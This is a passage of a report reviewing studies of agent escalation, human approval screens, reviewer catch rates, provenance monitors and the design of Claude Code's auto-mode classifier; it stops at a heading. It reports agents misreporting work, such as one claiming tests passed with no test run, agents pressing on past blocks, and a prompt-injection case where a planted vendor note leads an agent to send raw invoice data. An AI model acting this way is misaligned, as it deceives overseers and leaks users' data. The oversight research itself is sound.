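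In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into 102 solvable programming tasks. Some of these faults could be fixed only with outside help, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. The agents could stop at any time and report that their work was unverified. In 98.6% of runs with a fault that required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to know they needed it, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until the 80-step budget ran out.

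When these agents had a tool for handing the job to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of further calls fell to 17.5. The share of runs with unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents that Lee and colleagues studied broke rules in workplaces where they had nobody to ask, and these results suggest that some of them might have asked if they could.

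How much the tool helped depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra sent a request in 93.7% of the runs that needed one, and Qwen3-Coder-30B in only 19.7%. But GPT-5.6 Terra was also responsible for nine of the ten runs in which a model gave up too early on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls.

Chen and colleagues added a monitor, written in ordinary code, for the Qwen model, which was reluctant to escalate. When the monitor detected a pattern that suggested a need to escalate, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions, it prompted the model to review what it could still do and provided a partly completed request form. On a new set of tasks, the model escalated in 42.5% of the runs that needed it, up from 16.3%. When the test environment then repaired the fault, the model completed 21.8% of the tasks, up from 7.6%. The monitor had no clear effect on ordinary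 tasks. The model still missed more than half the necessary escalations because it made the final decision on whether to escalate. Where code can recognise the pattern reliably, it could send the request without leaving that decision to the model.

A request also has to give its recipient enough information to act on. A judging model rated 74.1% of the requests as meeting this standard. Nearly all the others described the fault well but left out some of what the agent had already done or tested.

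### A minimum that the model cannot go below

In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) do not let the model decide which approvals are required. They are concerned that a model may recognise a risk and still fail to request the approval that company policy requires. They studied how a call-centre business gives new employees access to its systems. The software chooses one of three routes for each person, listed here from least to most strict: standard, enhanced and human approval. The policy requires human approval for any manager or contractor with access to highly sensitive data.

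Under their floor rule, code works out the least strict route that the policy allows, and the system carries out

final route = max(model's choice, policy minimum),

where "max" means the stricter of the two. If the model chooses "enhanced" for a contractor with high data access, the system changes the route to "human approval". If it chooses "human approval" for a junior employee whose minimum is "standard", its choice stands. When several policy rules apply, the strictest one sets the minimum.

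The proof that the final route never falls below the minimum has two cases. If the model gives a valid answer, the system uses the stricter of two routes, which cannot be less strict than either. If the answer is invalid, the system uses a route the code derived from the policy, which also meets the minimum. The result holds for any model, but only if the policy and the employee's record are correct. A contractor wrongly recorded as a permanent employee may get through without approval.

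Pacella and colleagues tested two small models, with and without the floor, on 166 invented employee profiles, which the business had checked for realism. The policy required approval for 43 of the profiles.

| System | Required approvals requested | Unnecessary approvals requested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| llama3.1 | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
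| llama3.1 with the floor | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |
| Policy code with no model | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |

Qwen2.5 chose "enhanced" for all 43 sensitive profiles, although they needed human approval. One answer listed the person's role, seniority and data access as reasons the case was risky, but still selected "enhanced" because that option added checks without requiring approval. The model got the approval decision right for 74% of all profiles because most needed no approval, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the failure.

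However, neither model had seen the policy. The prompt listed the three routes and advised caution with elevated data access, but it didn't say when approval was mandatory. Qwen2.5 therefore guessed the company's threshold wrongly rather than disobeying a rule it had been given. The experiment cannot show how well a prompt containing the policy would have worked. Shang and colleagues provide better evidence on that, as their policy prompt prevented most violations but not all.

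The perfect results with the floor follow from the formula, and the policy code achieved the same results without a model, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge. In one run, the floor overruled Qwen2.5 on 143 of the 166 profiles. The experiment also gave a model no credit for spotting a risk the policy had missed, because it treated the policy as the correct answer and counted every additional request as a mistake.

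Such requests take up reviewers' time, and the floor never removes them. With the floor, llama3.1 sent reviewers 51 cases instead of 43, an increase of 19%. In the earlier queueing example, a similar increase in requests more than tripled the average wait.

### What happens as people take a larger part

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a person took part in 397 tasks, including customer service, programming, research and bargaining. In the default arrangement, the agent could ask the person for information, feedback or approval. This raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models, compared with agents working alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, gained nothing, perhaps because it could not use the answers it received.

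For programming and research, they also tested GPT-4.1 with a person who volunteered information without being asked.

| Tasks | Agent alone | Agent can ask | Person also volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

With the volunteered information, the agent solved 27 tasks it had previously failed but failed 13 it had previously solved. A judging model attributed seven of the new failures to input that came too early and six to redundant or distracting input.

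GPT-4.1 simulated the people in these experiments and also judged the results that a program couldn't check. Wu and colleagues repeated 60 of the tasks with three other models playing the person, and GPT-4.1 still did 15 to 25 points better with the simulated person than alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on one simulator. But changing only the simulated person's manner, for example from cooperative to adversarial, moved the success rate in bargaining by up to 63 points, so a real manager could produce very different results.

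On the 35 tasks that involved actions needing permission, the share with no unapproved action rose by 26.9 points on average. Part of this gain comes from how safety was defined, because an agent working alone cannot get approval, so any protected action it takes counts as unsafe. The more useful finding is that GPT-4.1 took no unapproved actions when it had only the approval channel. The system's policy was to send medium- and high-risk actions to the person, so this result probably reflects a fixed rule more than the model's judgement.

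### Train the model, or fix the minimum

The argument for training models to escalate is that only the model may notice a problem that no rule covers. A purchasing rule that checks only amounts will allow a 12,000-euro order even if the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, but a well-trained agent might find the change odd and ask a human about it. Trinh and colleagues showed that training can improve this kind of judgement. Newer versions of the models in all these tests already exist and may be better at it.

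The argument for a fixed minimum is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When a policy already defines the required approvals, training a model to request them has no advantage over code that always requests them. The training experiments also covered predictions and missing facts, not mandatory approvals, and none of them compared a trained model with a coded minimum on the same cases.

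Under the floor rule, a company can have both, because the model can only add requests. Those additions still need to be worth the reviewers' time. Suppose 1,000 orders fall below the manager's threshold and 20 of them are bad. If the agent flags half of the bad orders and 5% of the good ones, the manager gets 10 + 49 = 59 extra requests, which cost 2,950 euros at 50 euros per review. If the manager rejects all ten bad orders, the extra reviews save more than they cost if a bad order wastes more than 295 euros on average. If the manager rejects only five, the average must exceed 590 euros.

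An agent that flagged 40% of good orders would add about 400 requests, which could delay the requests that policy requires. The required requests should therefore go to the front of the queue. The company should also rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever it changes models, because even models from the same family can differ widely.

Pacella and colleagues' system logs both the model's choice and the final route, so a company can count how often managers refuse or change orders that reached them only because the model escalated them. If managers almost never do, the company can instruct the model to escalate less often. If they keep refusing the same kind of order, the company can add that kind to the fixed minimum that always goes to a manager, so that escalation won't depend on the next model recognizing it.

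## Controlled studies of people reviewing agent actions

Holding a bad order for a manager prevents a loss only if the manager refuses it. The cost formulas so far have used invented error rates for the manager. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured real reviewers' error rates by mixing bad requests or faulty work with good ones and counting how many of the bad ones the reviewers stopped. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, depending on who the reviewers were, what they saw and how often something was wrong.

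### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest study of approval prompts appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a change to its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. They worked with the agent in a test environment, approving or refusing its commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a routine prompt. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

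In the published totals, 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, the model-based checker that Sistla and colleagues also tested, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. A company therefore shouldn't assume that people will catch what a model-based checker misses.

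Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people get less careful as they answer more requests. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of why testers approved the commands, though, because more than 80% of those who met one early also approved it. They may have already been in the habit of approving, since users approve nearly all such prompts in ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't state whether the timing of the swap was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had answered 50 or more prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

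The 13.6% is the refusal rate, and the share of testers who noticed the danger may be higher. They were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a command they recognised as destructive. Programmers whose own files were at risk would probably be more careful. On the other hand, people usually pay more attention when they know they are being evaluated. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether some people catch most such commands and others hardly any.

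Anthropic sells the classifier and published the results to support making it the default. The company does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked actions in this test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode evidently does not block indiscriminately, because it blocked few harmless runs when Sistla and colleagues compared it with their own system. An outside team still needs to repeat the test that produced the low figure for people, preferably with programmers working on their own projects.

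### Unwanted actions described in plain language

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study with no company sponsor, Yan (2026) found much higher refusal rates. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

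Several differences could explain why the participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests were unwarranted, which would make most people more cautious. The session had only 18 prompts, and the participants had no other work to do. The prompts also described each action in ordinary language, whereas programmers often see only a command. A command that starts a setup script looks routine even though the script could do anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 incident reports.

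Some of the approvals in Yan's study were probably not mistakes. Of the participants who decided on everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was away.

For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred ten of them to the participants, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. Participants still approved the unrequested actions 46.1% of the time.

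A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In the terms used for the purchasing company, "never" is a hard constraint and "ask" is an escalation constraint. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

Their "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, along with 11 that the task required. The "ask" rules sent 199 unrequested actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (66.8%). Overall, this group stopped only 39.6% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than the people who had set no rules. Yan cannot say why they approved so many. They approved 24 of 56 actions that they had previously said the assistant should never take. A company that already knows it doesn't want an action should forbid it rather than leave the decision to someone answering a prompt.

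### When the harm lies in earlier steps

A clear description of an action isn't enough if the problem comes from something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know that the file contains raw invoice rows and that the user asked the agent to send only totals.

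Their approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, makes this connection for the reviewer. It quotes the instruction, shows the exact action, and states the consequence. In this case, the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer decides whether it is one and can open the recorded events behind the statement.

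Hossain and colleagues tested the screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
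| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with a stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers the full log, which reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the short description. Stating the consequence reduced them by a further 8.3 points, but with only 20 people per screen, this could be chance. After adjustment for task type and length, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

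Stating the consequence improved review, but decisions took about twice as long as with the short description, though about five seconds less than with the log. In the earlier queueing example, two reviewers who each took three minutes per case could easily handle 20 cases an hour. At six minutes per case, they would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing.

Reviewers also rejected more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed, though the differences are small enough to be uncertain. Wrongful rejections become a bigger problem when harmful requests are rare. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and the rates for the best screen still applied, reviewers would stop about 8 harmful requests and reject about 140 legitimate ones. But people who rarely see a harmful request would probably reject fewer requests of both kinds. The 75.8% catch rate with that screen is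 therefore better evidence of what attentive people can do than of what a manager will do in routine work.

### The monitor behind the screen

In this experiment, the stated consequences were correct. In a working system, a monitor would have to produce them. Hossain and colleagues built one that records the agent's actual tool calls, ignores the agent's own account of them, and tracks where the contents of each file came from. When the agent creates a file *z*′ from the inputs *z*₁ to *zₖ*, the monitor applies the rule

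*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*),

where *L* is the set of known sources of a file. A new file inherits all the sources of its inputs, even if the agent used only part of them. Raw invoice rows therefore remain among the sources of report.csv whatever the agent calls the file. The monitor compares the pending action with the user's instruction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

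In a test on 120 actions that would have completed a violation, the monitor detected 107 (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. On 120 harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. When Hossain and colleagues removed the record of where files came from, the detection rate for violations that took several steps fell from 86.2% to 60.0%.

They also used the monitor as a gate that blocked every violation and every unknown case without asking anyone. Among runs with planted instructions, the share ending in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one on Qwen3-8B. With the gate, each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both models are small and old, and the runs repeated 24 scripted scenarios, so a current agent in a real company could do better or worse. When some records were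 missing, detection of the multi-step violations fell to 63.8%, and the Llama agent completed 76.7% of its legitimate tasks instead of 83.3%.

The invoice instruction "summary totals only" can be a hard constraint rather than a matter for human judgement if the system knows where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving the unknown cases to people and telling them which evidence is missing. They didn't test how well people decide such cases or whether reviewers would notice a wrong consequence statement. A wrong statement could be worse than none if it made a harmful action look safe.

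### Faster checking and false confidence

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger in a screen that people liked. They asked people to judge whether the finished answers from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, were right. In a first comparison of summaries, reviewers recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the designs. Reviewers who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

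They then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the matching screenshots, and tested it on 12 employees of a large technology company. Half of the answers were wrong. When reviewers correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary screen. Their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, with 37 of 48 answers judged correctly on the new interface and 35 on the ordinary screen. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64.

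With so few people, the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, but the new interface's green ticks may explain it. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent's log presented as met, even if the log was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks reassured people. A summary written by the payment agent might reassure a manager in the same way. Such summaries also omit a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports with logs of their work and found that the reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed no test run.

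Confidence was just as poor a guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants resolved only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed.

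The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairs. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

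The agent sometimes produced code that visibly failed the checks. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. Because every hidden defect came with passed checks, Dissanayake and colleagues cannot show how much the passed checks contributed. Still, a purchasing company should be careful about showing a manager a row of ticks for the supplier, budget and tax code, because those checks do not establish that the desks are worth 60,000 euros.

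### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue and automation bias can both lead a reviewer to approve a bad request. Fatigue grows with the number of requests, while automation bias, or over-reliance on the system, can affect even the first request of the day. A company can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often, but that won't necessarily make reviewers more sceptical of the agent.

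Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals therefore doesn't show that the reviewer has examined the agent's work and come to trust it. If a system grants an agent more freedom after 50 approvals in a row, those approvals may reflect the reviewer's fatigue rather than satisfaction with the work.

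In a randomised experiment on automation bias, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as the work of an AI system. Some participants had to supply the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. This small extra task made them mark fewer figures as wrong, whether or not the figures were wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A purchasing system that demands a written reason for a refusal but not for an approval could have the same effect.

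Participants caught 82% of spelling errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying the reporting rules. Managers mostly have to judge the second kind, because code can check the simple ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve results, though it was less than one pound. People with a less favourable view of AI overlooked fewer errors but also marked more correct figures as wrong. Beck and colleagues didn't experimentally vary these attitudes, so making a reviewer more sceptical might not have the same effect.

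People sometimes lean towards rejection. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among the cadets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Asking for permission to continue also differs from giving advice to a decision-maker, because approval lets the work go on and refusal creates more work.

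A high catch rate can also come from general caution, which stops many sensible actions along with some bad ones. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised screen-operating agents avoided manipulative website designs more often, largely because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. They still tended to overlook manipulation outside the agent's immediate path.

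### The cost threshold with an imperfect reviewer

The rule by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assumes a perfect reviewer. These catch rates can replace that assumption, as in the following calculation, which is original to this report.

As before, let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. The reviewer now stops a share *d* of wrong actions and, for the moment, never rejects a right one. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. If it asks, the company pays for the review and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is

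*R* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*E*.

Asking is cheaper when *R* < *d*(1 − *p*)*E*, which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *R*/(*dE*).

Suppose a review costs 50 euros and an error 1,000, or 20 reviews. The threshold then depends on the catch rate as follows.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Ask when the agent's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Volunteers with a stated consequence | 75.8% | 93% |
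| Volunteers with a short description | 45.0% | 89% |
| Anthropic's testers, average | 13.6% | 63% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | about 5% | 0% |

In the last row, a review would save no more than it costs even if the agent were certain to be wrong.

If an agent with an 80% chance of being right acts alone, the expected cost is 200 euros. Asking a perfect reviewer reduces this to 50 euros, and asking one who catches 75.8% of errors reduces it to about 98 euros. With a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the cost rises to about 223 euros, because the review costs more than the errors it prevents.

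The formula only shows when a review of a given quality is worth its price, not whether the agent should act alone. An action with an expected loss of 200 euros may not be worth taking at all, and the company could block it, write a more precise rule or give the reviewer better information.

Poor review also raises the order amount above which asking a manager is worthwhile. In the earlier example, this threshold was 50,000 euros with a perfect manager. It rises to about 66,000 euros with a catch rate of 75.8%, and to about 368,000 euros with a catch rate of 13.6%.

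The assumption that reviewers never reject a good action is too generous, since the volunteers with the best screen rejected 14.2% of legitimate requests. Let *w* be the share of right actions that the reviewer rejects and *F* the cost of each such rejection. Asking is then worthwhile when

*p* < (*dE* − *R*)/(*dE* + *wF*).

For the volunteers with the best screen, the threshold falls only from 93.4% to 92.5% if a wrongful rejection costs as much as another review. It falls to about 79% if a wrongful rejection costs as much as an error, for example because the company loses an important contract.

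In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) apply a published rule of this kind to river temperature predictions, with a reviewer who can be wrong in either direction. They prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases sent for review. In their data, the model was right in about 93% of those cases, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the results worse.

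All these formulas treat the catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as a company sends more requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests that the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th on. In a set of 125 actions by coding agents, sending everything to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the 64% with the highest risk scores let 42% through, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived.

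Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on people, so the simulation shows only that asking reviewers more often can be less safe if they tire in this way. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but they started at 17%, not 100%. If a company's managers start that low, sending them fewer requests won't be enough.

A company can measure its own managers by planting fictitious bad orders among the real ones and blocking them after the approval step so that none can go out. Even a small test is useful. If managers catch 20 of 30 planted orders, their true catch rate is probably between 49% and 81%. When an error costs as much as 20 reviews, that range puts the threshold between about 90% and 94%. The catch rate affects the threshold much more when it is low, and a company whose managers caught only 3 of 30 should improve the review before adjusting any threshold.

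## Evidence from systems in use

Planted orders test managers in their own jobs, but only on invented cases. Data from working systems cover real requests, made under real workloads and pay, but most don't measure the catch rate.

### Alibaba's customer-service experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. It covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba used employee numbers to randomly assign 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, while the other 345 worked without it. Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks. From 15 to 31 August, it answered some of the 302 workers' customers. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods.

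The agent could handle only standardised problems, which made up 5.8% of all chats. A worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any time, while also answering other customers without the agent. Two monitoring programs could also hand a chat to the worker. One checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and the other checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service.

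The experiment measured how long a chat lasted, whether the customer came back about the same problem within seven days, and the customer's rating from one to five. Only 17% of chats received a rating.

Eligible chats became 16.8% shorter in the group with the agent, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, although a similar rise was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day. In chats that workers handled alone, ratings rose by 0.09 points and duration fell by 1.8%. Workers with the agent switched away from these customers less often, presumably because the agent had taken over some of their other work. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and neither measure of quality clearly changed.

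### What happened after each kind of escalation

The agent finished only 35% of its chats without a person taking over. To judge the takeovers, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group handled from the start. The table shows the differences.

| How the agent's chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
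| Program escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over before any program did | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The duration figures are the paper's own and treat differences in log duration as percentages. The exact percentage changes are +21%, +50%, +10% and −48%.

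When the problem was technical, human staff made up for the agent's limits. Customers were as satisfied as those helped by a person throughout, and no more likely to come back. But their chats took about a fifth longer than those that went straight to a person. If an agent hands over most cases of a certain kind, a company would do better to send those cases directly to a person.

Takeovers went much worse once the customer was frustrated. Workers sent 8.9 messages on average after these takeovers, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. A language model rated their messages as asking for less information and offering weaker solutions, but showing about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers put in less effort because they thought the customer was already lost. These escalations also tended to come late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement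 did so earlier, with better results.

The case for earlier escalation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it because Alibaba randomised who had the agent, not when or why a chat escalated. The matching accounted for the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, but it couldn't account for how angry the same customer would have become with a person. Every agent chat in the "frustrated" row involved a customer who seemed to have lost patience, while many customers in the matched chats probably never did. That row's figures therefore probably exaggerate the damage. Only 446 of the chats in that comparison had ratings.

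Ratings also fell by 0.86 points when nobody took over, even though those customers came back no more often. The fall after a late takeover may therefore partly reflect how customers felt about the agent, regardless of what the worker did afterwards.

None of the three outcomes measures harm. A customer might give five stars and never return if the agent paid a refund that the rules forbid, but give one star to a worker who correctly refused it. The experiment is good evidence of how well people can finish a job that an agent has started, but not of whether they stop an action that should not go ahead. The agent dates from May 2024, and a current one would probably need help less often.

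### How Claude Code combines rules, a checker and a person

Automatic mode in Claude Code, the checker that did better than paid testers in the study described earlier, is much closer to the full design. Anthropic's documentation sets out how the program decides about each action:

1. It applies the rules that users and administrators have written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule holds it for a person, and a narrow "allow" rule lets it through.
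2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from certain protected ones.
3. It sends almost everything else, including most shell commands, to a classifier, which is a second language model.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

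The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's explanations might otherwise lead the classifier to a bad decision, as might text that an attacker had planted in a file.

Anthropic designed automatic mode's classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This hard constraint can still fail if the model does not recognise that an action falls into this category. Another protection, which works by matching commands, prevents any "allow" rule from approving a recognised command to delete a critical folder, such as the user's whole home folder.

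The program blocks an action when the classifier gives no verdict. It is less strict in unattended runs, where there is no user to ask. The original design ended such a run after too many blocks. Now the program blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, which keeps long jobs from being cut short but also gives the agent more chances to find a way around the block.

When an agent gives work to another agent, the classifier reviews the task beforehand, each action that needs review, and the finished work. The first review matters because the second agent receives its task as if the user had written it, so a task that the first agent invented would look fully authorised. This is close to the constraint laundering that Besanson describes. The final review is weaker because, if it finds a problem, the program still delivers the second agent's report, with a warning added.

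Users can also set limits by writing an instruction such as "don't push" in the conversation. The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but it has to find the instruction again at each check, and the instruction may be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for users who need a firm guarantee.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers who have added their own safeguards. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block recursive deletion outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stopped the classifier from approving messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking tool calls by hand when working on production systems. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, so they illustrate how people use it but are not evidence of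 how well it works.

### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The agent can't overrule the approval step, but users can remove it, and more frequent interruptions give them more reason to do so. Automatic mode partly addresses this by ignoring the broadest "allow" rules while it is on.

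The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a job. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted because it describes the whole job, while a prompt may show a single command. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans, because they also reject plans to ask for changes, and many rejections probably concern taste or missing features. But it does suggest that people who approve nearly every command still read and judge plans.

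The purchasing company could use this by showing the manager a plan for furnishing the whole office before the agents place 20 separate orders. It would still need a check on each order, since the agents might not follow the approved plan.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and automatic mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from users who had agreed to its use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

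Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Automatic mode didn't become the default until August, so users chose their own mode. They may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

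The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and the two modes may differ in how often their sessions are flagged. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 automatic ones, the reported rates would give about six sessions with serious harm under manual approval and about seven in automatic mode, reversing the ranking. These counts are invented, and the real ones could just as easily make automatic mode look better. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions or a margin of error.

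The severity grades are also uncertain because a model assigned them, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with it. It's also unclear how the model treated an action that the agent suggested and the user then knowingly approved. As in the tester study, Anthropic was assessing its own product.

The comparison is consistent with the tester study, and it gives no sign that removing most prompts made ordinary use more dangerous. But it compares automatic mode with the way people really use prompts, not with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to production systems.

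### What automatic mode misses

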